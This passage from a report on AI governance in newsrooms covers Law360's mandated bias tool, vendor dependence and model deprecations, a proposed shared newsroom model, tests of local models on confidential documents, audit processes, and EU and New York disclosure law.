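Some disputes have ended in agreement. Staff at the Philadelphia Inquirer, one of the papers that printed the list of invented books, approved a three-year contract that limits the paper's use of AI, according to Editor and Publisher's *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*. CBS and the small Vermont site VT Digger also agreed to contracts that include AI terms in spring 2026.

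### Law360's bias detector

An owner can also use a tool to influence what journalists write. LexisNexis, which owns the legal news service Law360, built it a set of AI tools. One of them, the "bias indicator", rates a draft's overall bias and flags lines for the reporter to make more impartial. Reporters could choose whether to use it until 15 May 2025, when the editor-in-chief, Anne Urda, made AI tools mandatory for every story. The required uses included headline drafting and "applying a neutral voice to copy" (Roush, 2025, *Law360 stories now must go through AI-powered "bias" tool*).

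Urda told staff the next day that the company was looking for ways to increase use of its AI tools, and gave little other explanation. According to NewsGuild, the mandate came after Teresa Harmon, a vice-president at LexisNexis, accused the newsroom of liberal bias, citing unspecified reader complaints. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the accusation and the mandate were connected.

About 90% of the newsroom's union members signed a petition asking the company to make the tool optional. They said it was unproven and that journalists should choose their own tools. NYC CLC's *Tell Law360 That You Want To Read News Produced By Humans*, an appeal from New York City's trade union federation, says the tool often marked quotations and court filings as biased. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Media News Daily* (2025) adds that the tool flagged descriptions that implied systemic problems.

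The company's concern had some basis. Reporters who share political assumptions may not notice a loaded word, and a tool that points one out could be useful. The petition did not ask the company to scrap the tool, and requiring reporters to run a check is less intrusive than requiring them to accept its edits. An auditor at Law360 would therefore ask who can overrule the tool, and whether a reporter who ignores its advice has to justify this to the same executives who complained about the coverage.

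### Why "neutral" is a contested setting

A bias detector has to compare a story with some standard for unbiased coverage. Suppose a legal news service covers 100 court rulings on a government's policies, and the government loses 80 of them. If the service reports every result accurately, about 80 headlines will be bad news for the government. A detector whose standard is equal amounts of good and bad news would flag this coverage as biased, and editors could avoid the flag only by softening accurate headlines or leaving out rulings. A detector that compared each headline with the ruling would not flag any of them.

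Removing words that express judgement doesn't solve the problem either, because in a court report a word like "unlawful" may accurately report what the judge found.

An auditor could test the tool with matched pairs, as researchers do in studies of discrimination. The auditor would give it the same sentence twice, for instance "The judge rejected the governor's argument", once about a Republican and once about a Democrat. If the tool flags only one version, it is treating the parties differently. A tool that flags both would pass this test but still discourage reporters from writing that a judge rejected an argument. The auditor should also have editors sort a sample of flagged lines into quotations, established facts and the reporter's own judgements. If most are quotations or facts, following the tool's advice would probably make the coverage less accurate.

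Staff at Law360 objected to following a tool's rules about wording, while staff at Politico objected because a tool had broken their own. Some people think the phrase "illegal immigrants" is partisan, and people who use it may well think a ban on it is partisan too. A summarising tool has to print the phrase, replace it or attribute it to the speaker, and each choice will seem biased to someone.

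The same problem is more acute in coverage of the war in Gaza. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* includes an engineer's account of a news organisation that was criticised for its reluctance to use the word "genocide". The organisation had chosen its own language, and the engineer did not say that an AI tool had caused the dispute. But an editor can apply a wording policy with some judgement, while a model given a blunt instruction may apply it badly. A model told never to use "genocide" might remove the word from an accusation that is the whole point of a story. With no instruction, it might shorten "the minister accused Israel of genocide" to "Israel's genocide", which presents the accusation as a fact.

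A newsroom could tell the model to keep the word when a named person or court uses it, and to always say who used it. Some readers and staff would still object, because attributing a claim also signals that the newsroom does not assert it as fact. No technical fix can settle that disagreement, but the newsroom can make sure that the people responsible for house style write the instruction, that all staff can read it, and that someone tests it on statements from several sides of the war.

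Owners have a legitimate interest in their publication's general direction, but they should not be able to change such an instruction without the newsroom knowing. Roth (2025) similarly argues in *System error* that a tool like the one proposed by Patrick Soon-Shiong, the owner of the Los Angeles Times, could serve the public, but only if editors and reporters help to weigh it against editorial autonomy and professional ethics.

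### A television station and its parent company

Local journalists may have little say over adopting a tool but still control what they broadcast. *Beyond the Summary* (2026) is an early report on a local television newsroom in the American Midwest whose parent organisation was introducing an AI-assisted editorial tool. The researchers began by observing the staff at work. They plan to map the division of tasks between people and the tool, interview journalists, and write a training manual with the newsroom.

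Staff felt pressured from above to use the tool. Before broadcast, they corrected output that read well but was wrong about their area. They had more work checking output against local knowledge, although the company had presented the tool as a way to save effort. Staff worried about having to learn new skills and about being replaced, but were reassured that people would stay in charge of how the newsroom used the tool and would still check the facts.

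These findings are provisional and come from one newsroom. The report does not give the number of errors or the amount of extra time, and the researchers could not observe mistakes that everyone missed. This limited evidence suggests that authority did not simply pass to the model, because staff still overruled it, although the parent company decided that they would have the tool.

Writing the manual may give staff some influence over how they use the tool, but not the power to reject it. An auditor should find out whether the station can switch the tool off without the parent company's permission, and whether the company extends deadlines or lowers output targets to allow time for checking. If the station needs permission to switch off a faulty tool, its editors are responsible for something they can't fully control.

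### Checking who holds each power

An organisation chart may not show who controls an AI tool. The regional site could check each power with a small exercise:

| Power | What the auditor asks for | What the auditor tries |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the tool on | A dated approval with a name, and the notice that staff received | Trace the newest tool back to the person who approved it |
| Change its instructions | Every version of the instruction, with the author and reason | Have a news editor request a harmless change, and record who has to agree |
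| Overrule its output | Examples of drafts that staff rejected | In a test copy of the system, have a night editor replace a draft without a manager's help |
| Stop it | The names of people who can switch it off at any hour | Run a drill on a quiet night and time how long it takes |

A vendor may hold some of these powers, in which case the exercise will show the newsroom where its own authority ends.

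The auditor should also ask when somebody last used each power. If no editor has stopped a tool in two years, the tools may have worked well, or editors may have been afraid to delay publication. The correction log and private interviews can help the auditor tell which. If the log contains several serious AI mistakes and the night editor says switching the tool off would mean missing the shift's target, the editor does not have the power to stop it in practice.

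## How do money and vendors limit a newsroom's choices?

The regional site can decide who may switch off its headline tool, but not what the tool will cost next year or whether the provider will still offer the model behind it. Sorrentino and colleagues observe that large publishers can build their own systems and specialist teams, while smaller and local outlets more often have to accept standard products on a vendor's terms.

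### Would newsrooms share a model of their own?

Emily Tseng, Meg Young and colleagues explored an alternative in *Ownership, Not Just Happy Talk*, the 2025 study that separates market forces from competition between organisations and effects on individuals. They worked with a senior product manager at a national news organisation and first planned to build a demonstration model from newsrooms' data. They then decided they needed to know why newsrooms would join or refuse such a project.

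The researchers interviewed 20 people for an hour each, among them executives, editors, product managers, labour organisers and reporters. After discussing how participants used AI, the researchers showed them an invitation to join the "Newsroom Tooling Alliance". Its members would pool their archives, keep their copyright, and pay cost price to use a model built by the alliance's own data scientists. Participants knew the alliance was fictional, but the invitation gave them something specific to object to.

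The researchers sorted the responses into macro, meso and micro tensions. The four macro tensions come from the market and the profession, so no newsroom can resolve them alone.

Newsrooms are under pressure to publish more with fewer resources. Participants described falling audiences and revenue, while finding and checking information remained expensive. One said local newsrooms struggled to pay their staff. A newsroom in that position will find it hard to turn down a cheap tool, even on poor terms.

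Newsrooms also have to follow their audiences to services they do not control. One participant recalled that Facebook had sent newsrooms free traffic for a long time and then suddenly changed direction, and thought OpenAI might do the same. Twitter slowed links to the New York Times and Reuters after Elon Musk bought it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

Newsrooms benefit from experimenting quickly with AI, but they have traditionally discouraged experiments. One participant said newsrooms used to punish people for trying to improve something that was not broken. Smaller newsrooms also often have no engineers or product staff to run experiments.

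Technology companies offer partnerships to the news industry, whose work they have used without paying for it. News Corp, Condé Nast, Vox Media and Axios signed agreements that let OpenAI use their material. The owner of a smaller media group complained that he had no bargaining power and that OpenAI simply took his material. Microsoft and OpenAI also put $10 million into AI projects at news outlets, part of it as credits for their own products. One participant involved with such grants was trying not to get journalists "hooked on OpenAI".

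The meso and micro tensions would make a shared model difficult even if someone paid for it:

| Level | Tension | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Meso | Cooperation against rivalry | Large organisations wanted to be better at AI than their competitors |
| Meso | Pooling data against protecting it | Reporters on joint investigations shared documents but held back the most sensitive |
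| Meso | Allowing new uses against limiting them | One member might want a use that another strongly opposed |
| Meso | Collective action against local control | Members would have to decide whether larger organisations got more votes |
| Micro | Commercial models against a journalists' model | A video producer planned shots with Claude, an exception to a policy against giving commercial models information |
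| Micro | Efficiency against the human element | AI wrote code in ten minutes instead of an afternoon, but a newscast with computer-generated presenters repelled one newsroom |
| Micro | Adding capacity against replacing staff | A team feared that automatic stories about sports scores would cost them their jobs |

Tseng and colleagues revised the proposal in response. The alliance would be a cooperative that adapted the most transparent open-source model. Members would choose which data to contribute, receive a share of revenue based on the amount and quality of their data, and vote on how the alliance used the data. They would also audit the results. If they voted for automatic sports reports, for instance, they would check the scores, compare how the reports described men and women, and look for missing context. Members could still make deals with AI companies. The alliance would consult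 workers' representatives separately from management.

Nobody has tested this design, and the paper does not estimate its cost. Members could withdraw articles from the pool, but a model already trained on those articles would still reflect them unless the alliance retrained it. Most of the 20 participants were managers and editors, and only two were reporters. The researchers conclude that commercial models are ill-suited to journalism because companies control them too tightly. The interviews support the narrower claim that many newsrooms distrust these companies. Several participants found the companies' products useful, and some doubted that a cooperative's model could perform as well.

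*Flipping the Script on AI in Newsrooms* (2026), from Brown University's Center for Technological Responsibility, describes a workshop on 30 April 2026 attended by about 40 journalists, researchers, technologists and organisers. One idea was for newsrooms to share LibreChat, an open-source chat interface that each newsroom can connect to its own archive and give its own instructions. The workshop's organisers considered this more practical than building independent models, which they treated as a longer-term possibility. LibreChat needs a model, so newsrooms would still depend on providers, but a newsroom that controls the interface has less to rebuild when it changes models.

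Participants broadly agreed that AI should not write stories for the public but could help with routine work such as public records requests. They found it harder to separate the two kinds of work in practice, because research often overlaps with writing. They also saw union contracts as a possible basis for shared standards. The NewsGuild's president told them that 67 of its agreements already contained terms on AI.

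### How a provider can put an audit out of date

A provider can change the model that a newsroom has audited, charge more for it or withdraw it. Some form of each happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within a month of its release on 9 June 2026.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer that day. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safety filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter would block more harmless requests during routine coding, and an older model, Opus 4.8, would answer them instead. After 7 July, subscribers on several plans needed usage credits for Fable 5.

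A data reporter who had tested Fable 5 in June might therefore have received some answers from a different model in July. Users got a notice when this happened. The change probably mattered much less for writing headlines, because the filter was meant to stop cyberattacks. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so a newsroom that had already tested one of them could have carried on.

Vendors do not always tell users about restrictions or changes. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised for how it handled another set of Fable 5 restrictions, on developing advanced language models, and decided to make them visible to users. Earlier in the year, developers had complained that unannounced changes to Anthropic's Claude Code tool made it worse. The regional site's monthly run of its 300 old articles could reveal a change like that.

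The terms for handling data can also change. Anthropic began requiring that customers' Fable data be kept for 30 days so it could investigate misuse. An audit of headline accuracy would not cover this change, but a reporter with documents from a confidential source would need to know about it.

A provider can also cut off a single customer. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* says that 60 employees could not continue working. Belo received an email saying it had broken the usage policy, but the email did not specify which rule. Belo could appeal only through a Google Form. NDTV reports that the company later regained access and that the suspension was a false positive.

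Most of these details come from public complaints by Belo's technology chief, Pato Molina. One case cannot show how often providers make this mistake. Davis and colleagues use the case to illustrate a failure that tests of the model would not find, since Claude itself had not malfunctioned. An auditor could have found the weakness by asking Belo's staff to work without Claude for a morning.

Licensing terms can also limit where an organisation may use a tool. JPMorgan removed Claude from its approved tools for staff in Hong Kong because of such terms, according to *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff* (Stanciuc, 2026). A news organisation with foreign bureaus should check that each bureau is allowed to use a tool before building a shared workflow around it.

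### What has changed since Simon's interviews

News organisations were worried about this dependence before most of them used chatbots. The researcher Felix Simon interviewed 134 people at news organisations in the United States, Britain and Germany, and 36 outside experts, for the Columbia Journalism Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the News* (2024). He held most of the interviews between July 2021 and December 2022.

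Publishers were using Google, Amazon and Microsoft for transcription, image recognition and cloud computing. They said that computing power was expensive, technology companies paid engineers far more than publishers did, and ready-made tools worked quickly. But the more a publisher built around one company's services, the more it would cost to leave. Simon warned that this exposed publishers to price rises and changes in the company's priorities.

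His clearest example is Graphiq, which supplied interactive graphics to the Associated Press, the Los Angeles Times and others. Amazon bought it in 2017 and ended the service for newsrooms. One journalist called the work they had put into it a total waste of time.

Simon did not include local news organisations, which probably have even less choice. When he conducted his interviews, publishers mostly used the big companies' AI for business and distribution. Now models also write text for readers, as McClatchy's Claude-based tool does, so a change by the provider can alter the journalism itself.

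The list of suppliers has also grown. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) counted the AI vendors named in companies' 2025 annual reports. Microsoft appeared in 98 reports, Google in 47, Amazon in 42 and OpenAI in 38, while 154 named smaller vendors. The count is only a rough guide, because it covers companies in general and fewer than a fifth of the reports named any vendor. More suppliers should make switching easier, unless the new ones all rent computing power from the same few companies, as one journalist told Simon they did.

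### Reuters, the BBC and the Guardian

Newsrooms with different sources of money also seem to use AI differently. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026), in *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths*, compared three of them using policies, trial reports and other public documents:

| | Reuters | BBC | The Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Sells news to other outlets and to financial clients | Public | Owned by a trust and relies heavily on readers' contributions |
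| Main use of AI | Analysing financial data and company press releases | Summarising articles, translating, and rewriting local stories in house style | Limited support tasks, such as transcription and analysing parliamentary documents |
| Stated safeguard | Journalists verify AI-generated claims | A journalist approves every AI-assisted story | A senior editor gives explicit permission |

The differences make commercial sense. A delay of 30 seconds can cost a financial trader money, and Reuters can publish some alerts within six to eight seconds. The BBC's reputation depends on impartiality, so an unchecked summary could do it more harm. The Guardian has no shareholders demanding lower costs.

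However, these are the organisations' own accounts of what they do. For example, a journalist can't check much in eight seconds, so an auditor at Reuters would want to see what verifying an alert involves.

Three cases also cannot show that funding caused the differences. There is only one organisation of each type, and the three differ in size, audience and subject matter as well as funding. Reuters might automate company results because they arrive in a standard form, regardless of who funds the coverage. The Guardian relaxed its policy in March 2026 although its ownership had not changed. The New York Times and Business Insider are both commercial, yet only Business Insider has tried AI-written stories. Researchers could test the idea better by comparing many organisations that cover similar news, or by tracking some before and after their funding changes.

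The Guardian's ownership did not prevent a conflict over AI. During a strike in December 2024, the National Union of Journalists objected to managers' alleged use of ChatGPT and Claude to suggest headlines and describe photographs. Management disputes the details.

### Running a model on the newsroom's own machines

A newsroom can avoid sending its documents to a provider by downloading a small model and running it on its own computers. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert, 2025) tested this on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory.

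They used two collections: 64 articles and reports about AI's effect on the environment, and 292 documents about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeen, including permits and legal filings. The system first summarised the collection and planned several lines of enquiry. For each line, it searched the documents and wrote a report with citations. It then combined the reports that passed an automatic quality check. A run typically took two to three hours.

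The researchers checked the separate reports claim by claim. They gave each invented claim one point if it was minor, two if major and three if critical, and averaged the points per report:

| Model | Documents | Claims supported by a cited passage | Points for invented claims | Invalid citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | Environment | 95% | 1.83 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Environment | 100% | 8.57 | 10% |
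| GPT-OSS 20B | Environment | 92% | 22.50 | 0% |
| Qwen 3 14B | Golf course | 98% | 1.00 | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Golf course | 100% | 1.50 | 0% |

Gemma ran out of memory on the golf course documents. GPT-OSS did well on them but badly on those about the environment, possibly because it mixed what it had learned about that subject in training with what it had found. A newsroom should therefore test a model on the kind of documents it investigates. It should also look beyond the share of supported claims, since Gemma scored 100% on that measure and its output still included a good deal of made-up information.

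Errors in the separate reports passed unchanged into the final one. Qwen, the most reliable model, added two severe new fabrications when it combined its golf course reports. The models also focused on building plans and permits, the main subject of the golf course collection, and overlooked other material that might have contained a story.

The test shows that a small newsroom can search confidential documents this way if a reporter checks every claim. It does not show how much quality the newsroom gives up, because the researchers did not run a leading commercial model on the same documents. They also made few runs, and small models' results can vary a lot between runs. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

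A local model also helps with audits because nobody outside the newsroom can alter or withdraw the copy on its computer, so old test results still apply until the newsroom changes something. But the newsroom needs someone to maintain the system and decide when to replace the model, and it still depends on a technology company for the training. Google made Gemma, Alibaba made Qwen and OpenAI made GPT-OSS, and journalists had no say in how these models were made. Sorrentino and colleagues call this limit a "participatory ceiling", meaning that people can influence how they use a system but not the basic decisions behind it.

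### What a contract can secure

A newsroom that buys its tools can ask for time to test a replacement. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a public model. An older version of the policy, *Model Deprecations*, promised at least six months.

The difference in notice affects which tests a newsroom can finish. Suppose the regional site wants to compare the old and new models on live headlines. It would again need about 2,200 headlines from each model, or 4,400 in total, to detect a halving of the night desk's error rate. At 40 headlines a day, it would publish only 2,400 in 60 days, but about 7,200 in six months. With the shorter notice, it could still run its 300 old articles through the new model in a day, but that test would detect only a large increase in errors.

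A vendor can use up some of that time before it tells its customers. If the vendor does nothing, the tool may stop working. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, the automation company Make warned its users that anything still using those models would fail after 15 June 2026 (Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*).

The site could ask its vendor for these terms:

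- At least 90 days' notice before the vendor changes the model or its standing instructions, with access to both versions during that time.
- The name of the model version that wrote each draft.
- A stated reason for any suspension, and a person who can review it the same day.
- A copy of the site's prompts, settings and logs in a form that another vendor's tool can read.

A small site may not get these terms, since losing one subscriber costs the vendor little. Several newsrooms could ask for the same terms together, which would be much easier than building a model together. But no contract would have kept Fable 5 running on 12 June, because the government's order took effect immediately.

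### The case for buying

Buying is still often the sensible choice, because a commercial provider can spend far more on its models than any newsroom can. One British executive told Simon that news organisations could not build everything from scratch and should not try. Newsrooms that buy can also get improvements without doing any work themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic released better models, cut costs for some users and added privacy safeguards for business customers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic also adjusted its safety measures in that release, which gave customers a reason to test their tools again.

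A local model may not save money either. A newsroom that buys a $1,500 computer to avoid paying a provider $1 per document search would recover the cost after 1,500 searches. At two and a half hours each, those searches would take more than five months of running day and night, and the newsroom would also have to pay someone to maintain the system. A newsroom that already owns a suitable laptop would avoid the purchase, but protecting confidential documents is a stronger reason to run a model locally than saving money.

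Owning a tool does not settle disputes about jobs either. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* describes an organisation that had built its own chat tool and dismissed proofreaders.

The regional site could reasonably buy its headline tool and keep leaked documents on a local model. To find out how dependent it is on its vendor, it could run its 300 articles through a competitor's tool once a year and record how long the switch takes and what it costs. If both tools failed, editors could write the headlines themselves, as long as the site had kept enough staff and time for the work.

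## What makes an organisation act on an audit?

Auditors at the regional site could prove that a tool misreports court cases, and it might still stay in use because the manager who can switch it off has already promised the owners the savings it brings. Whether anyone acts on an audit depends partly on how the auditors work and partly on whether somebody can impose consequences for ignoring them.

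### An audit in five stages

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a process for companies to audit their own AI systems before launch. Eight of the nine people who wrote it worked at Google. The process draws on methods from industries that have audited their products for decades. Makers of medical devices, for example, keep a design history file, which records how they developed and checked a product. Safety engineers use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways a product could fail and what each failure would do.

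The auditors are employees, but they do not belong to the team building the product. Their work has five stages:

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents | Who signs at the regional site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the system is for, whom it could harm and which principles it must meet | Ethical review and social impact assessment | Editor-in-chief |
| Mapping | Identify and interview the people involved, and start the FMEA | Stakeholder map, interview report, first FMEA | Lead auditor and desk heads |
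| Collecting documents | Check which records exist | Checklist, model card, datasheet describing the training data | Product manager and vendor |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, then rank the risks | Test results and risk chart | Lead auditor and the editors who marked the errors |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree what to do | Mitigation plan, design history file, audit report | Managing editor |

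The signatures are an addition for newsrooms. They give the auditor a named person to go back to if a document turns out to be wrong.

Suppose a news site wants to put a three-sentence AI summary at the top of every article, and asks its standards editor and a data reporter to audit the tool first. When scoping the audit, they ask who a mistake would harm. A wrong summary of a planning application would be embarrassing, but one that turned "accused" into "guilty" could do serious harm to the person named, so the auditors want to focus on court reports. They face a structural conflict because the site has already paid for a year's subscription to the tool and court reports attract many of its readers. The editor-in-chief may prefer to sign a scope that covers how to use the tool but not whether to use it.

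In the mapping stage, the auditors interview staff and list possible failures. One is that the night editor will approve summaries without opening the articles. She may not want to admit this to colleagues, especially if her manager will read the notes, so the auditors could rate the failure as unlikely. They can check her account against the publishing log for existing tools, using the log only as staff have agreed.

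The auditors then ask for the model card, the tool's full instruction and the vendor's own test results. The vendor sends a brochure and says the rest is confidential. According to Raji and colleagues, auditors can sometimes require a product team to write missing documents, or write the documents themselves. A small customer has no such power over a vendor, so this is another structural conflict. The auditors should mark the missing items "refused", because if the product manager marks them "not applicable", the report will look more complete than it is.

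The auditors test the tool on 300 routine stories and 100 court reports. Two editors find serious errors in three of the routine summaries (1%) and eight of the court summaries (8%). Court reports make up a tenth of the site's output, so the expected error rate across all summaries is about 1.7%. The product manager wants to report 1.7% and the court reporter wants to report 8%. Both figures are correct, and choosing between them is a political conflict over whose risk counts. The risk chart should list court reports separately, because it is meant to combine the likelihood of a failure with its severity.

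The auditors also write some difficult cases, such as a trial in which the defendant and a witness share a surname. They count these separately because they are harder than normal work. None of this shows whether editors would catch the tool's mistakes. The site needs the planted-error test to find that out.

In the last stage, the auditors and the product team write a mitigation plan together. They recommend launching the summaries on routine stories, leaving them off court reports and testing again in three months. The managing editor has already given the owners a launch date for the whole site, and the two auditors will go back to working for her after the audit, so a "high risk" rating in the draft could easily become "medium risk" in the final report. The site can make this harder by keeping every draft in the design history file and requiring the managing editor to give written reasons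 for rejecting a recommendation.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the process with two invented clients. One wants a camera that takes a photograph when people smile, and the auditors approve it after some changes. The other wants software to screen for child abuse, and the audit might end with the company cancelling the project. Invented examples cannot show that companies following the five stages act on their findings more often than others. The paper also leaves open how a company should choose which systems to audit and what level of performance is good enough. At the regional site, somebody would have to decide before the tests whether an 8% error rate is too high for court summaries.

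### Why audits often change little

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, along with examples of audits by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultancies. They concluded that it was fairly uncommon for audits to lead to consequences such as a redesigned product, a recall, a new company policy or a ban.

Most of the academic papers in the collection came from computing conferences, where researchers may care more about a new method than about getting a product changed. Change can also come years later, or have several causes. The review is therefore more reliable as evidence that publishing an audit is not enough than as an estimate of how often audits fail. The study of gender classification led companies to improve their systems, but it appears to be an exception.

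Auditors' tools may be part of the reason some organisations don't act on audits. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues catalogued 390 tools and interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. Tools for discovering harms, communicating results and campaigning for change were much less common than tools for evaluating systems or managing standards. The practitioners often adapted existing tools or built their own. The paper also cites a survey of 152 practitioners, in which 62% used existing tools but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit.

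The researchers finished collecting auditing tools in September 2023, so they missed most of those written for current language models. The number of tools is also only a rough guide to what auditors lack. An auditor may need no software other than email to persuade a managing editor to switch off a newsroom tool, but does need someone with a duty to reply, which few evaluation tools can provide.

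### Insiders and outsiders

Internal auditors see more than outsiders and can recommend changes before launch. But Raji and colleagues acknowledge that these auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and that an audit can become a way to manage the organisation's reputation. External auditors are more independent, but may face retaliation from the company or attacks on their method.

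Paying an outsider does not remove the problem, because a consultancy that hopes the regional site will hire it again next year also has a reason to write "medium risk". Birhane and colleagues count anyone with a contract with the audited organisation as an internal auditor, including a consultancy. This is broader than the usual meaning of "internal", but it draws attention to who pays the auditor.

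Giving outsiders some data may not be enough either. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting whether people would reoffend and the other predicting healthcare coverage. The simulated auditor had the simple task of estimating whether the model treated different groups equally, using either summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Removing or altering individual-level data to protect privacy could greatly increase the auditor's errors.

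The researchers chose an easy task, so the effect may be worse in harder audits. But they studied differences between groups of people, and the effect may not be the same size for errors in news summaries. They also warn that an organisation could release poor data to appear cooperative while its failures stay hidden.

A small sample alone can give an organisation reason not to act on an audit. If the site gave an outside auditor 50 court summaries and four contained serious errors, the estimated error rate would be 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 19%. A managing editor could reasonably call that inconclusive. If 40 of 500 summaries had serious errors, the estimate would still be 8%, but the interval would narrow to about 6% to 11%.

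A newsroom could combine access with some independence by having its own staff gather the evidence and an outsider choose the sample and re-mark part of it. The outsider would also have a contractual right to publish a summary. Two regional sites with different owners could do this for each other at little cost. Each site would still depend on the other's goodwill, but neither auditor would be judging their own boss's project.

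### What European law requires

The disclosure rule and the exception for reviewed text described earlier are in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. The full guidelines, issued in July (European Commission, 2026), include an example close to the regional site's. In that example, an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision needs a label unless it has been through human review or editorial control.

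The review has to cover the substance of the text. The guidelines require reviewers to have relevant knowledge and judgement, and at a minimum to check the facts. Correcting the spelling, approving a text without engaging with it, having another AI system review it or simply having an editorial policy does not count. The editor who checked the spelling of "Council to close two libraries" and published it would not have qualified for the exception.

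The exception also stops applying if AI substantively changes the text after an editor has signed it off. In the earlier example of an error that passed through several tools, a newsletter tool wrote a new summary of alerts that had already gone out. Under the guidelines, that summary would need its own review or a label, even if an editor had approved the original article.

National authorities enforce these rules in most cases. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Auditors can ask for evidence that someone checked the facts in each unlabelled summary, and news organisations can point to their existing professional standards. Krisztina Rozgonyi, a researcher quoted in Journalism Funders Forum's *Transparency as an Obligation* (2026), thinks ordinary professional editing will qualify, but that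 smaller outlets may have to put their policies in writing for the first time. An outlet that builds its own chatbot may also take on a provider's duties.

The law does little to help an auditor once a newsroom is willing to label its AI-written text. A site could label every summary, stop reviewing them and publish more errors while still complying with this part of Article 50. The duty to label text also does not cover a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user, because nobody else can see it, although the user must still know they are dealing with AI.

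Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI policy at Czech Television, helped to develop the EU's code of practice on labelling. She told the Reuters Institute that she was sceptical about how the exceptions would work, because it is easy for a journalist not to open the sources an AI tool cites. Organisations can sign the code to show that they comply. Those that do not sign can expect authorities to ask for more detail about how they label AI content, which is another reason to record what reviewers checked.

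The EU has postponed the Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A headline tool is unlikely to count as high-risk, but a system that scored journalists' performance might.

### Two New York laws

New York's legislature passed the FAIR News Act, a bill on AI in news, in June 2026. According to TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*, the bill then needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature to become law. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* describes it as having gone further than any other state bill on AI in news.

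The bill would require a conspicuous disclosure on news content that generative AI had substantially created, but The Post-Journal (2026) reports that it exempts content eligible for copyright registration. US copyright protects human authorship, so the exemption would reward a different kind of work from the European one:

| What an editor does with an AI summary | EU exception | New York exemption |
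|---|---|---|
| Checks every fact and changes nothing | Probably applies | Probably does not apply |
| Rewrites it thoroughly without checking the facts | Does not apply | Probably applies |
| Corrects the spelling | Does not apply | Probably does not apply |

The European test is better for an auditor concerned with accuracy. Under the New York test, readers learn more about who wrote the words, which matters to journalists worried about authorship and jobs. The NewsGuild of New York (2026), which campaigned for the bill with unions for screenwriters, actors and directors, called it "an important first step". The bill as first introduced also covered disclosure to news workers and workplace protections, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08962*.

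Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18.

The other 373 may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. In practice each employer decides whether the law covers its tool, so an outsider cannot tell an employer that is ignoring the law from one that is exempt.

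The European rule has a similar weakness. A reader who sees an unlabelled summary cannot tell whether an editor checked it or the publisher ignored the law. A regulator could find out by asking for the records, but someone has to give it a reason to ask. News organisations could help by publishing how many AI summaries they ran each month and how many a person reviewed.

### Standards and union contracts

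An organisation can also voluntarily adopt a standard that requires it to act on audit findings. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks through which an organisation controls its use of AI. It requires internal audits, regular reviews by senior management and corrective action when the organisation fails to meet the requirements. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets the standard.

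A certificate gives an organisation a reason to act on an audit if losing it would drive customers away. A vendor selling software to banks and publishers might lose business that way, but few readers are likely to choose a local news site because it is certified. The certificate also covers the management system rather than the output, so a company could have excellent procedures and a headline tool that still confuses "consulting" with "closing". A newsroom buying from a certified vendor should check which parts of the business the certificate covers, then ask to see how the vendor handled its last serious complaint.

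Staff can enforce a union contract, as in the Politico arbitration, and a union could also negotiate terms about audits. For example, the contract might require management to answer any serious finding within 30 days or switch off the tool until it does. Such a clause would not ban any use of AI. It would help only where staff have a union with the money and patience for a dispute.

A clause like this also needs a clear definition of "serious". If the managing editor alone decides what counts as serious, she can avoid the deadline by calling every finding minor. The auditor should classify each finding, and management should have to explain any disagreement.

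### How the Financial Times approves a use of AI

Most newsrooms will have to rely mainly on their own rules. *Tricky Trade-Offs on a Transparency Spectrum* (Lohn and Simon, 2025) describes the rules at the Financial Times (FT), using internal documents and 13 interviews with 12 managers and specialists. Liz Lohn was the FT's product director for AI, which gave the study unusual access but is also a reason to read it cautiously. The FT could review the final draft to protect confidential information, but otherwise had no influence over the study.

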